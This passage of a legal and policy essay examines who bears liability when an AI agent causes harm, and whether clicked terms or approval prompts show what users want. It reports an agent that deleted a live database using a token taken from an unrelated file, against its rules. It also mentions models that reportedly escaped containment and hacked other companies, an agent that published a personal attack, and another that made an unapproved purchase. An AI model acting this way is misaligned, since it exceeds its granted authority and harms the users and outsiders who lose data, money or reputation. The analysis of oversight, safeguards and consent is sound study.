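The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote the fullest first-hand account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. He posted it the next day, before he knew whether anyone could recover the data.

PocketOS was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host. It needed a token, a code that works like a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting live data. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway required no confirmation.

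The volume held the live database and its backups, and the newest other copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to collect their cars. Crane spent the day helping his clients rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway could not tell him for more than 30 hours whether the data still existed. On Sunday he reached its chief executive, Jake Cooper, who had the data restored within 30 minutes (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Railway had kept separate disaster backups off site.

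Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully privileged token and an old route into Railway's system that lacked the usual delay on deletions. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, his colleague Mahmoud Abdelwahab acknowledged that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but a command sent directly by software took effect at once. Railway has since added the delay to those commands too. Crane had complained that Railway offered no way to limit a token's powers. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but admitted that the process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick".

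Leib asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either company when it reported the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane called this a confession, but a model's explanation of its own actions is weak evidence of their cause, and the command log is more reliable.

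### Access without permission

Both sides agree that nobody told the agent to delete the database. A human contractor might have had implied authority to delete a disposable test volume, since people who repair test systems often do that. But the contractor would not have had authority to take a credential issued for another job and risk live data on a guess.

The agent also had a written rule against destructive commands that the user had not requested. As the agent quoted it in its explanation, the rule covered commands for git, a system that tracks versions of code, so it did not literally cover storage at a cloud host. A human contractor would probably have understood that the same caution applied there. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, concludes that instructions and access are separate layers of authority, and that access usually determines how much damage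 is possible.

The agent's access has some legal weight in a dispute between PocketOS and Railway. Railway received a command with a valid token and could not see what Crane had asked the agent to do, much as a shop cannot see a customer's private spending limit. It therefore has a good argument that it was entitled to treat the command as its customer's. Railway may still have failed to take reasonable care in designing a system that would carry out such a command instantly and that kept the customer's backups with the original data.

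### Four companies that might bear the loss

PocketOS bears the loss unless it can recover from someone else, and it may owe money to the rental companies under its contracts with them. Its conduct would count against it in a negligence claim, because it left a powerful token where the agent could read it and had no recent copy of the data elsewhere. Crane says he would never have stored the token there had he known what it could do. His position on the backups is weaker, because he quotes Railway's documentation as stating that wiping a volume deletes its backups.

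PocketOS could sue Cursor's maker for breach of contract, but software terms usually disclaim warranties and often exclude liability for lost data and lost profits. A claim for misrepresentation looks more promising. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as describing "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands that might destroy live systems. The maker would point out that "can stop" is a weaker commitment than "will stop". Crane also reports that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a "critical bug" in a mode meant to restrict the agent, after an agent had deleted files despite an instruction to halt. This acknowledgement helps show that the maker could foresee this kind of accident.

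The economic loss rule could bar a negligence claim. Under this rule, American courts generally limit the parties to a contract to remedies under contract law when the only harm is financial. California's highest court applied it in *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022). PocketOS could reply that its data is property and that the agent damaged it. Courts have disagreed, mostly in insurance disputes, about whether data counts as property that someone can damage.

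If PocketOS bought access to Claude through Cursor, it may have no contract with Anthropic to sue under. It could instead try product liability, which can make a manufacturer pay for a defect without proof of carelessness. American courts have not settled whether software is a product, although in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims about a chatbot app's design go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Anthropic could also rely on the rule for component makers in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. A component maker is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into a product and that made the product defective. Cursor's maker decided what tools to give the model and when the agent had to ask for permission, so PocketOS would have to identify a defect in Claude itself.

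Railway seems the most exposed on the facts. The 48-hour delay on its dashboard shows that it already had a safer design. Its later repair is less useful as evidence, because federal courts don't admit later repairs to prove negligence. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asks for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS lost its own. An employee replies that such deletions are immediate and permanent, as the documentation states. The exchange hurts Railway's defense by showing that it knew about the danger, but helps it by showing that it had warned its customers. Railway could also invoke the economic loss rule and any limits in its contract.

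All these claims are smaller because the data was recovered. PocketOS's loss is mainly staff time, disruption and perhaps some unhappy clients, the kinds of loss that software contracts most often exclude.

### A $50,000 loss under typical caps

Suppose a similar firm loses $50,000 in refunds, overtime and cancelled subscriptions after a deletion like this one. The firm pays $60 a month for its coding tool and $400 a month for hosting. Each contract caps liability at twelve months' fees under any legal theory, and the tool maker's cap also protects the model developer, which supplies the tool maker. A jury finds all four companies at fault.

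| Company | Share of fault | Share of the loss | What the firm can collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm itself | 40% | $20,000 | Nothing |
| Tool maker | 30% | $15,000 | $720, shared with the model developer |
| Cloud host | 20% | $10,000 | $4,800 |
| Model developer | 10% | $5,000 | Nothing beyond the shared $720 |

The firm collects $5,520 and bears the other $44,480. The jury's percentages hardly matter. If the jury assigned all the fault to the tool maker, the firm would collect only $720, so being cleared of fault would leave it worse off. If the contracts also excluded lost profits, the firm might recover less than the caps allow.

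Courts enforce liability caps more readily between businesses than against consumers, but with limits. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), California's highest court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury to another's person or property. California courts also generally refuse to enforce a release from liability for future gross negligence, meaning an extreme departure from ordinary care. A tool maker might lose the protection of its cap if it kept advertising a safeguard it knew didn't work, but probably not because of one ordinary bug.

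### An outsider who accepted nobody's terms

Now suppose a photographer shares the firm's office and keeps her archive on a drive connected to the same network. The agent deletes the archive, and she loses $50,000. She has never used the coding tool or agreed to anyone's terms.

The firm's click cannot waive her claim, because the claim belongs to her and she never authorised the firm to give it up. Otherwise, anyone could escape liability to a stranger for an accident by signing a contract with a friend. The Uber passenger whose wife had ordered the ride kept his right to sue in court for the same basic reason.

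The $720 cap therefore doesn't limit what the photographer can recover from the tool maker. In California, a court can order any one of the people jointly liable for an economic loss to pay all of it. If a jury finds both the firm and the tool maker at fault, she can collect the full $50,000 from the tool maker, even if its share of the fault is 30 per cent. The click-through terms can still change who pays in the end. If they require the firm to cover claims that others bring against the tool maker (an indemnity), the tool maker can try to recover the $50,000 from the firm, but it loses money if the firm is bankrupt.

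She still has to prove her case, and the tool view of AI agents makes that harder. If a human employee had carelessly wiped her drive in the course of his work, the firm would owe her compensation even if its managers had done nothing wrong. If the agent is only a tool, she must show that a person or company was careless, for example by giving the agent access to her drive. If she can't, she may have no one to sue, even though the same view makes a user pay for an unwanted $900 bicycle.

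Some outsiders' claims will fail for reasons unrelated to anyone's terms. A traveller who finds no car at the rental counter and pays $80 more elsewhere can claim from the rental company under her booking. Her claim against Cursor's maker or Railway would probably fail because she has lost only money. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's highest court rejected negligence claims by businesses that lost customers when a gas leak emptied the neighbourhood but suffered no injury or property damage.

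*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a real case involving someone outside the agreement between an agent's operator and its provider. In February 2026, the maintainer of a software project rejected a coding agent's contribution, and the agent then wrote and published a personal attack on him. Its operator had reportedly told it to find bugs, propose fixes and blog, and did not review the post before it appeared. If the post contained false statements that damaged the maintainer's reputation, he could sue for defamation regardless of that agreement, but he would have to prove that a person or company was at fault.

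### "The AI did it" as a defence

A California statute, AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Cursor's maker therefore could not defeat a claim in California merely by proving that the agent deleted the volume without instructions.

The statute doesn't create liability, though. A defendant can still dispute causation, argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, blame someone else, or rely on a contractual cap. In the $50,000 example, AB 316 might help the firm win its case, but the firm would still collect only $5,520. The photographer benefits more because her claim isn't capped.

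Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has taken a similar position. He spoke at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of containment and hacked other companies (Stan, 2026, *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*). Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, quotes Ferguson as asking why anyone would blame a tool for doing what it was told. Ferguson wants to rely on existing law and said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan adds that the FTC has reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI safety evaluator METR.

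Ferguson said that when companies had claimed an AI system escaped their control, the records showed it following instructions. That description doesn't fit PocketOS well, because Crane's agent broke its instructions, as Brinsa points out, though it stayed within the access it had. Ferguson could still reply that people supplied the token and the tool and left out the confirmation step. That is a good reason to look for a responsible person, but it doesn't prove that any particular person was careless.

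His remarks are also not law, and the FTC Act doesn't let a company like PocketOS sue for damages. If the agency did act, Ferguson's record suggests that it would look at marketing. In 2024 he dissented from a case against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, because the case rested only on a possible harmful use. On the same day he supported a case against DoNotPay for deceiving customers about what its AI could do. He would be more interested in what Cursor said about its guardrails than in its agent's ability to delete a database.

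Criminal law offers less help. The federal anti-hacking statute requires intentional access, and Paul Ohm, a law professor, told a Senate subcommittee that it is poorly suited to autonomous agents. In *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) reports a similar warning from Gabriel Weil, another law professor, that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and current law might leave nobody liable. This warning applies most to laws that require intent. A negligence claim requires only carelessness, so the photographer has a chance.

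Two proposals in Congress would go further. A proposal from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. This would do little for PocketOS, since using a token left in a file takes little hacking skill. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, so claimants would not have to prove a lack of care, which is the hardest part of a negligence case.

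### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU is already moving toward Trahan's draft, though only for some victims. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and cloud software. A manufacturer is liable for damage caused by a defect even if it was not careless, and the maker of a defective component, such as a model, can be liable alongside it.

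The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer does not comply. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

PocketOS could not claim under these rules because only natural persons can. The directive also excludes destroyed data that the owner used for professional purposes, so it would not cover the photographer's working archive. But if the agent had wiped a neighbour's family photographs, the neighbour could claim for the financial loss, such as the cost of restoring them. If the neighbour could retrieve everything from a free backup, there might be no loss to claim.

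Under Article 15, a manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to people the directive covers, even if they are its own customers and clicked to accept a $100 cap. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not money lost on a bad purchase, so it doesn't help the man with the $900 bicycle.

The starting date may cause disputes. OpenAI extended dots to its cheaper plan in the European Economic Area on 2 December, a week before the cut-off, and could argue that the old rules cover that version. But the directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one, and providers often update their AI agents.

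### Yao's proposal and the objections to it

Yao would have courts ask at what point an AI agent departed from the plan it shared with its user. The proposal, from June 2026, borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who explains joint action partly through plans that fit together and adjust to each other. Yao doesn't claim that software has intentions. The theory serves to show which familiar legal rule suits each kind of interaction:

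- **Pure tool use.** The user controls each step, and ordinary product liability applies.
- **Collaborative planning.** If the user sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, whose client is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. If the user follows the agent's advice, the rules on professional negligence and misrepresentation apply.
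- **Autonomous drift.** The agent pursues an aim that the user never gave it. Yao compares this to an employee on a "frolic", who has left his job to do something of his own, so that his employer is no longer liable. The developer would then be strictly liable for a defective design.

Yao's main example of the second type is a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. This was not drift, because the sponsorship was a means to his goal, but he had not approved it. Yao would hold responsible the companies that let the agent make such a commitment without a spending cap or a confirmation step.

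The PocketOS deletion looks like the same type of case. A court would first ask whether a human had set a goal and whether the record connects that goal to the harmful step. Crane's firm had set a task, and the agent deleted the volume to clear an obstacle to it. The court would then ask whether the step was within the permissions granted and whether the agent took a high-risk action without confirmation. The token technically allowed the deletion, but PocketOS had issued it for another purpose, and the deletion was irreversible as far as anyone knew. Under Yao's approach, much of the blame would fall on the companies that left out the confirmation step, but their share would be reduced because PocketOS was also careless.

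Developers would have to meet what Yao calls a "Reasonable Agent" standard. Their agents would ask before high-risk acts, show how certain their advice is and where it comes from, check periodically that they are still pursuing the user's goal, and keep logs that no one can secretly alter. If logs under a company's control were missing, a court could hold that against the company.

The main rival approach is strict liability. David Vladeck argued in 2014 that it may be the only stable solution, because highly autonomous machines strain the usual rules so badly. On that view, a victim should not need to reconstruct an agent's plan to get compensation. Yao replies that fault rules can still work if courts have good logs, but accepts that strict liability compensates victims better where such evidence is unavailable. Others favour compulsory insurance or compensation funds. Yao thinks these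 can work alongside the proposal, but warns that insurance alone could make companies careless.

Yao's reply doesn't fix a problem with the comparison to contractors. When a client isn't liable for a contractor's methods, the victim can still sue the contractor, but a victim can't sue software. The comparison may therefore excuse the user, but it doesn't show why the developer should pay. To hold the developer liable, Yao has to rely on product liability or proof of negligence, with all the obstacles that PocketOS would face in making those claims.

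Developers could also manipulate the line between a bad means and a new aim. A developer is strictly liable if the agent drifts to a new aim, but can argue about fault if the agent chose a bad means. It would therefore prefer logs that connect every act to the user's goal, and a language model can produce a plausible connection for almost any act. The agent at PocketOS, for example, linked its deletion of a whole database to a credential mismatch.

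Even if fault were allocated perfectly, the caps between a firm and its suppliers would remain. Yao gives some weight to a user's choice to let an agent act without asking, if the choice is informed, specific and proportionate to the risk. A developer who knowingly turns off confirmations for deletions, after a warning that deletions are permanent, has accepted much of that risk. General terms that she accepted months earlier, before the agent had access to any database, are much weaker evidence that she accepted the risk.

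## Can consent support alignment to user preferences? Unread terms and approval prompts

On Yao's test, a click on general terms counts for little. Other people give it much more weight. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend, and one common form of it, alignment to user preferences, aims at software that does what its user wants. A provider that designs its AI agent this way could defend an unwelcome purchase as follows:

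1. The user accepted the provider's terms and the product's settings.
2. Her acceptance shows what she wants the AI agent to do.
3. An AI agent that stays within the terms and settings therefore follows her preferences.
4. Its conduct is therefore justified.

Few providers would state this argument so bluntly, but a company relies on something very similar when it answers a complaint about a year's supply of detergent by citing its terms and the user's spending limit. The argument concerns justification, not liability, so it could fail even where a court would make the user pay.

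### What users accept

In law, the user has usually accepted the terms, whether or not she read them. It is less clear that she accepted the settings, because a user who has never opened the settings page has the provider's defaults.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval of each action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that since August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in "auto mode", in which an automated check reviews each action and blocks the risky ones. A user who had never touched the setting went from approving nearly every action to approving very few, and all she did was keep using Claude Code after a notice. Her settings before and after the change can't both be good evidence of what she wanted.

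The evidence on whether people read the terms is worse for the argument. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence agreement, and most of those read at most a small part of it.

Bakos and colleagues' 2009 working paper used January 2007 data from a panel of American households that had installed software to record every web page they visited and how long they stayed. The researchers counted anyone who kept a licence open for more than a second as having accessed it, which probably made the figure too high. Many visitors to a software company's website only want a manual or help with a fault, so the researchers tried several definitions of a shopper, from someone who viewed two pages to someone who began to pay, but the result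 hardly changed.

That version of the study left out companies that made buyers click "I agree" at checkout, so it measured how many people open a licence of their own accord. There is little sign that requiring agreement makes more people look. Marotta-Wurgler (2012), in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, found that displaying a licence more prominently had little effect on how many people read it.

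*The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2018) tested whether people read terms before agreeing to them by asking 543 participants to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. About 74 per cent used a quick-join button that skipped the privacy policy. No one could skip the terms of service, which would have taken at least 15 minutes to read, but participants spent an average of 51 seconds on them. The terms allowed NameDrop to share users' data with the National Security Agency and with employers, and required users to give up their first-born child as payment. Of the participants, 93 per cent agreed to the terms and 98 per cent missed these clauses.

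The participants were undergraduates, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 and over. In *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022), 83.4 per cent accepted terms that required them to give up a kidney or another "redundant organ". They thought they were reviewing a website before its launch and could delete their accounts afterwards, so a few may have noticed the clause and treated it as a joke. But the shoppers in the browsing study were choosing real products and read even less.

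Five in six older Americans accepted a social network's terms that included giving it a kidney. Their acceptance doesn't show that they wanted to give one, so it doesn't show that they wanted the other terms either.

Not reading the terms could still be sensible. Economists have argued that a minority of careful readers can protect everyone else, because a seller that can't tell who reads has to offer good terms to all its customers. In an example by Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde, a third of buyers have to read for this to work. Bakos and colleagues found that at most 0.2 per cent do. They also estimated the cost of one term that favours buyers, a promise of maintenance and support, and concluded that a seller would do better to lose every customer who reads than to offer it. Sellers may still avoid harsh terms to protect their reputations, so unread terms need not be bad, but their quality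 doesn't depend on what the people who accept them want.

Acceptance does show that the user wanted the product and expected nothing outrageous in the small print. Ayres and Schwartz (2013), in *The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, propose that sellers periodically find out what their customers believe the terms say, and that courts enforce an unread term if it is at least as favourable as the median customer expected. A provider of AI agents would then have to ask its users whether they expect to pay for purchases that the software makes against their instructions. If most of them said no, a clause buried in the terms would not be enough to make them pay.

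### Legal assent, informed consent and preference

The claim that acceptance shows what the user wants runs together three different things.

| | What it takes | In the detergent example |
|---|---|---|
| Legal assent | Conduct that a reasonable observer would take as agreement | She ticked the box |
| Informed consent | A free decision by someone who understands what she is agreeing to, its main risks and the alternatives | She would have had to know that the AI agent might buy in bulk, and agree anyway |
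| Preference | Ranking one outcome above another, whether or not she tells anyone | She would rather have had one bottle |

Informed consent is best known from medicine. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court held that a doctor must tell a patient about the risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. A signed form can help prove that this conversation took place, but it does not replace it. Under European data protection law, consent to the use of personal data must similarly be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. Ticking a box beside general terms will seldom meet either standard.

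Consenting to something is also different from preferring it. A woman can knowingly agree to her husband's choice of restaurant while preferring another. If a neighbour lets himself into her house and mends a dripping tap, he does something she wants, but she never gave him permission to come in.

The neighbour's case is a problem for alignment to user preferences. Even if an AI agent could predict with certainty that the woman would love a $600 armchair, it would have no actual authority to buy the chair until she said or did something that allowed the purchase.

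The American contract law scholars Robin Kar and Margaret Jane Radin would deny that she accepted most of the terms. In *Pseudo-Contract and Shared Meaning Analysis* (2019), they argue that a contract consists of the meaning the two sides shared, judged by the norms people follow when they communicate cooperatively. A company that sends thousands of words it knows nobody will read is not communicating cooperatively. Kar and Radin call such text "pseudo-contract" and think courts should not enforce it.

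On Kar and Radin's approach, the woman and her provider share an understanding that the software will shop for her and that she will pay for what she asks for, but probably not that she will pay for whatever it buys. Llewellyn's "blanket assent" would bind her to any unread term that was not unreasonable, whereas Kar and Radin would first ask whether the provider had actually communicated the term to her. Their account fits the reading studies better, but American courts still generally enforce unread terms.

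Kar and Xiaowei Yu later applied the idea to privacy policies, and Pasquale and Carter (2025) replied in *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*. Pasquale and Carter agree with the criticism of small print but doubt that removing it would give consumers much control, because companies would put the same demands into a few plain paragraphs that people still would not read. They expect many consumers to have software review the terms instead. An "automated consumer agent" would interview its user briefly about privacy, then refuse terms she would dislike. They compare the interview to Five Wishes, a short form on which people record the care they want at the end of their lives.

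Her answers in such an interview would be much better evidence of her wishes than a click, because they would at least be about what she wants. But she has to get the software from someone, and she will probably accept its terms, too, without reading them. Pasquale and Carter warn that companies that want her data could build and promote their own consumer agents, which might play down bad terms or even collect more data on the pretext of explaining them.

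### What approval prompts show

An approval prompt avoids some of these difficulties because it appears when the AI agent is about to act and covers a single act rather than thousands of words of terms. If users thought about each request, their answers would be strong evidence of what they want.

Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. That rate alone doesn't show whether nearly all the requests are harmless or people click without looking. Suppose an AI agent makes 1,000 requests, and the user would object to 30 of them if she thought about it. If she reviews them carefully, she refuses those 30 and approves 97 per cent. If she instead refuses 3 per cent at random, she still approves 97 per cent, but that includes about 29 of the 30 she would object to.

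Telling the two users apart requires knowing how they respond to bad requests. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. During each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command that would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

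Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default. The testers were also working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. That might explain the low overall rate, but it doesn't explain why the rate fell as sessions went on, since the stakes were no higher at the start. (Testers who click quickly may have seen more prompts, which could account for some of the fall.)

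The two figures suggest that an approval is weak evidence that a command was acceptable. If users approve 97 per cent of ordinary commands and 86 per cent of dangerous ones, an approval raises the odds that a command was acceptable by only about 12 per cent. A refusal multiplies the odds that it was dangerous by about four and a half. The calculation is rough because the figures come from different groups of people, but it gives designers a reason to learn much more from a user's refusals than from her approvals.

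Users pay more attention to some approval requests than to others. When Claude Code presents a plan for the whole task, users reject 39 per cent of the plans. A plan describes in words what the AI agent intends to do, whereas a permission prompt often shows only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but lets the agent run anything in the script. Of the 290 problem reports the paper examines, 31 involve a prompt with too little information for the user, and 80 involve users who had switched to automatic approval.

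Automatic approval becomes more common with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code work without any approvals in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with about 5 per cent for new users (a turn is the work between the user's message and the point where Claude stops).

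Anthropic infers that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and the interruptions are good evidence that many of them are still paying attention, though they can interrupt only what they notice. But people who never came to trust the software may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, so the figures don't show how any one person's habits change.

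Standing permissions are even weaker evidence of what a user wants. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any command starting with "python", which in practice is almost the same as allowing every command. A user who writes such a rule wants the prompts about Python to stop, but it would be strange to infer that she also wants Python to be able to delete her files.

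Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely participants checked a request depended partly on trust, time pressure and the importance of the task, so the same person might approve a command one day that she would have questioned on another. The researchers advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences. They also want tools to let users specify whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach. Otherwise, an agent stopped from deleting a folder may look for another way to delete it.

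All these people write software for a living, but Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who don't. Each supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action, and a second had a model review them. A third group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

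People who had written their own rules blocked the least unrequested activity, 20 percentage points less than people who approved each action and 14.5 points less than the model. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until a prompt appeared, and they then approved most of the prompts. The 35 people in this group faced 245 unrequested actions, of which 148 went ahead, including 133 that participants had approved when asked.

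Some participants may have decided that an unrequested action was a good idea. The day was simulated and the money wasn't theirs, so the experiment can't show whether they changed their minds or approved the action by reflex. This uncertainty would matter much less in agency law, where a user's approval can give an AI agent authority even if she barely glanced at the screen and her approval is weak evidence of what she wants.

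### Staying within the settings

Even if a user chooses her settings carefully, an AI agent can stay within them and still do something she doesn't want, such as buying a year's supply of detergent for less than her spending limit.

In an example from Anthropic, one of its employees asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Auto mode stopped it because the role went far beyond the request. A check limited to whether Claude was technically able to assign that role might have let it through.

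A thoughtful defender of alignment to user preferences would rely on more than the terms and settings. More formal versions of the approach describe what a person wants with a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number. For each possible act, the software estimates the probability of each outcome, multiplies it by the outcome's value and adds up the results. The total is the act's expected utility, and the software chooses the act with the highest one. The software isn't given the user's utility function, so it has to infer it from what she says and does, and it can ask her when its estimate is uncertain.

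Suppose the AI agent estimates a 70 per cent chance that the woman wants a year's supply of detergent. Buying it now saves her $30 if she does and wastes $100 worth of money and cupboard space if she doesn't. Buying a single bottle is the safe choice, with a value of zero, and a prompt takes up $2 worth of her attention.

| What the AI agent does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Buys a year's supply | 0.7 × $30 − 0.3 × $100 | −$9 |
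| Buys one bottle | | $0 |
| Asks a careful user to approve a year's supply, and buys one bottle if she refuses | 0.7 × $30 − $2 | $19 |
| Asks a user who approves as readily as the people in Anthropic's figures | 0.7 × 0.97 × $30 − 0.3 × 0.864 × $100 − $2 | −$7.55 |

Asking is easily the best choice if the user thinks before she answers. But if she approves 97 per cent of what she wants and 86 per cent of what she doesn't, the agent would do better to buy one bottle without asking. A shopper who sees a price would probably be more careful than a tester looking at code, but an AI agent that treats every approval as considered will still overestimate how much it has learned about what the user wants.

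Asking users to choose between options could help, because a question such as "One bottle or a year's supply?" can't be answered with a reflexive yes. Claude Code already asks questions of this kind. In Anthropic's data, it stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops).

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a more fundamental objection to this approach, which they call "preferentist", in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). The approach assumes that preferences adequately represent what people value, that a rational person acts to maximise expected utility, and that an AI system is aligned with her if it does the same on her behalf. They argue that a utility function ranks everything on one scale, although people have values that they can't trade off against each other and often have no settled ranking at all.

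Preferences also leave out people's reasons. The woman may prefer one bottle because her flat is small, or because she wants to use less plastic. If a shop offers a year's supply of concentrate in a small plastic tub, the AI agent needs to know which reason she has. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align an AI system with standards that suit its role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake has agreed on.

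A defender of alignment to user preferences could reply that a rich enough utility function would include the user's reasons. It might in principle, but nobody could work out that function from a click and a few approvals. The alternative is also hard to carry out, because the people with a stake may not agree. Amazon and Perplexity, for example, disagreed about whether a shopping agent should have access to Amazon's store.

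### What agency law would add

Desai and Riedl reach a similar view from agency law, which they argue "demands an update to value-alignment", their name for training that steers a model away from unwanted outputs and actions. They start by comparing value alignment with implied authority, because a principal's instructions always leave gaps and the goals that engineers give to software are always incomplete. Agency law and value alignment both have well-developed ideas about how to get an agent to do what someone wants and no more.

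But computer scientists have written far less about loyalty. Desai and Riedl quote a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which a rational agent chooses the action it expects to maximise its "performance measure". The definition doesn't specify whose interests the measure should serve. Desai and Riedl want developers to make a human agent's duty of loyalty part of alignment, including openness about conflicts of interest.

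Suppose two bottles of detergent cost the same and clean equally well, and the user doesn't care which she gets. One earns the provider a dollar in commission. Either bottle satisfies her preferences, but a loyal human assistant would not choose one for the commission without telling her.

The user probably has a preference against hidden commissions, as most people probably do, but she can't express it by approving or refusing purchases when she doesn't know that the commission exists. A separate duty of loyalty is therefore still necessary, and Desai and Riedl are right that someone has to build it in without waiting for her to ask. "Demands" is a strong word for it, though, because agency law imposes no duties on software. Their argument is best read as advice to developers about what a well-designed AI agent should do.

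### Delegating without full information

A provider has a better defence than the four-step argument, which is that people delegate without full information every day. Few people who hire an accountant or an electrician could say what either will do. Agency law lets a principal give authority in general terms without foreseeing every act. Hardly any delegation would count as consent if it were judged by the standard of the reading studies.

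The user also continues to guide the AI agent after she clicks to agree. When the year's supply of detergent arrives, she can send it back and type, "One bottle at a time." She can lower the spending limit, disconnect the shop or cancel her subscription. After six months, the agent's record of what she corrected and what she let pass may describe her wishes better than anything she could have written at the start.

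Anthropic's data partly support this defence. The most common reason users interrupted Claude Code, at 32 per cent, was to correct it or supply missing technical context. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Such exchanges could bring an AI agent closer to doing what its user wants.

The defence succeeds for routine purchases that the user can see and undo. If a woman has received and used one bottle of detergent every month for a year, her provider has good reason to let the AI agent order the thirteenth without asking. Like the service station owner who watched her mechanics give discounts, she has also shown by her conduct that she allows it. But the terms contribute almost nothing to this result, which rests on what she did after accepting them.

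The defence is much weaker when she can't see what happened. She will never correct a commission she doesn't know about, or an email to a colleague that she never finds in her sent folder, so her silence about them isn't evidence of what she wants.

It also depends on having a chance to put mistakes right. In Anthropic's study of agents that other companies had built on its models, only 0.8 per cent of actions appeared to be irreversible. That is reassuring, although Claude did the classifying and almost half of the activity was software engineering. A rare mistake can still do serious harm. The AI agent at PocketOS deleted data in nine seconds, and a correction afterwards would have taught it something but not restored the data. Revoking an agent's authority likewise stops future acts without undoing past ones.

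The comparison with accountants and electricians also leaves out the safeguards that professionals work under. A patient who knows nothing about anaesthetics can reasonably agree to have one because the anaesthetist has trained for years, holds a licence and is liable for carelessness. These protections make up for much of what the patient doesn't understand. Consumer terms for AI agents mostly disclaim warranties and cap liability instead. Everyday delegation therefore supports relying on uninformed consent where the delegate owes real duties, but gives much less support to a provider that has used the same click to limit what it owes.

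### People who accepted nothing

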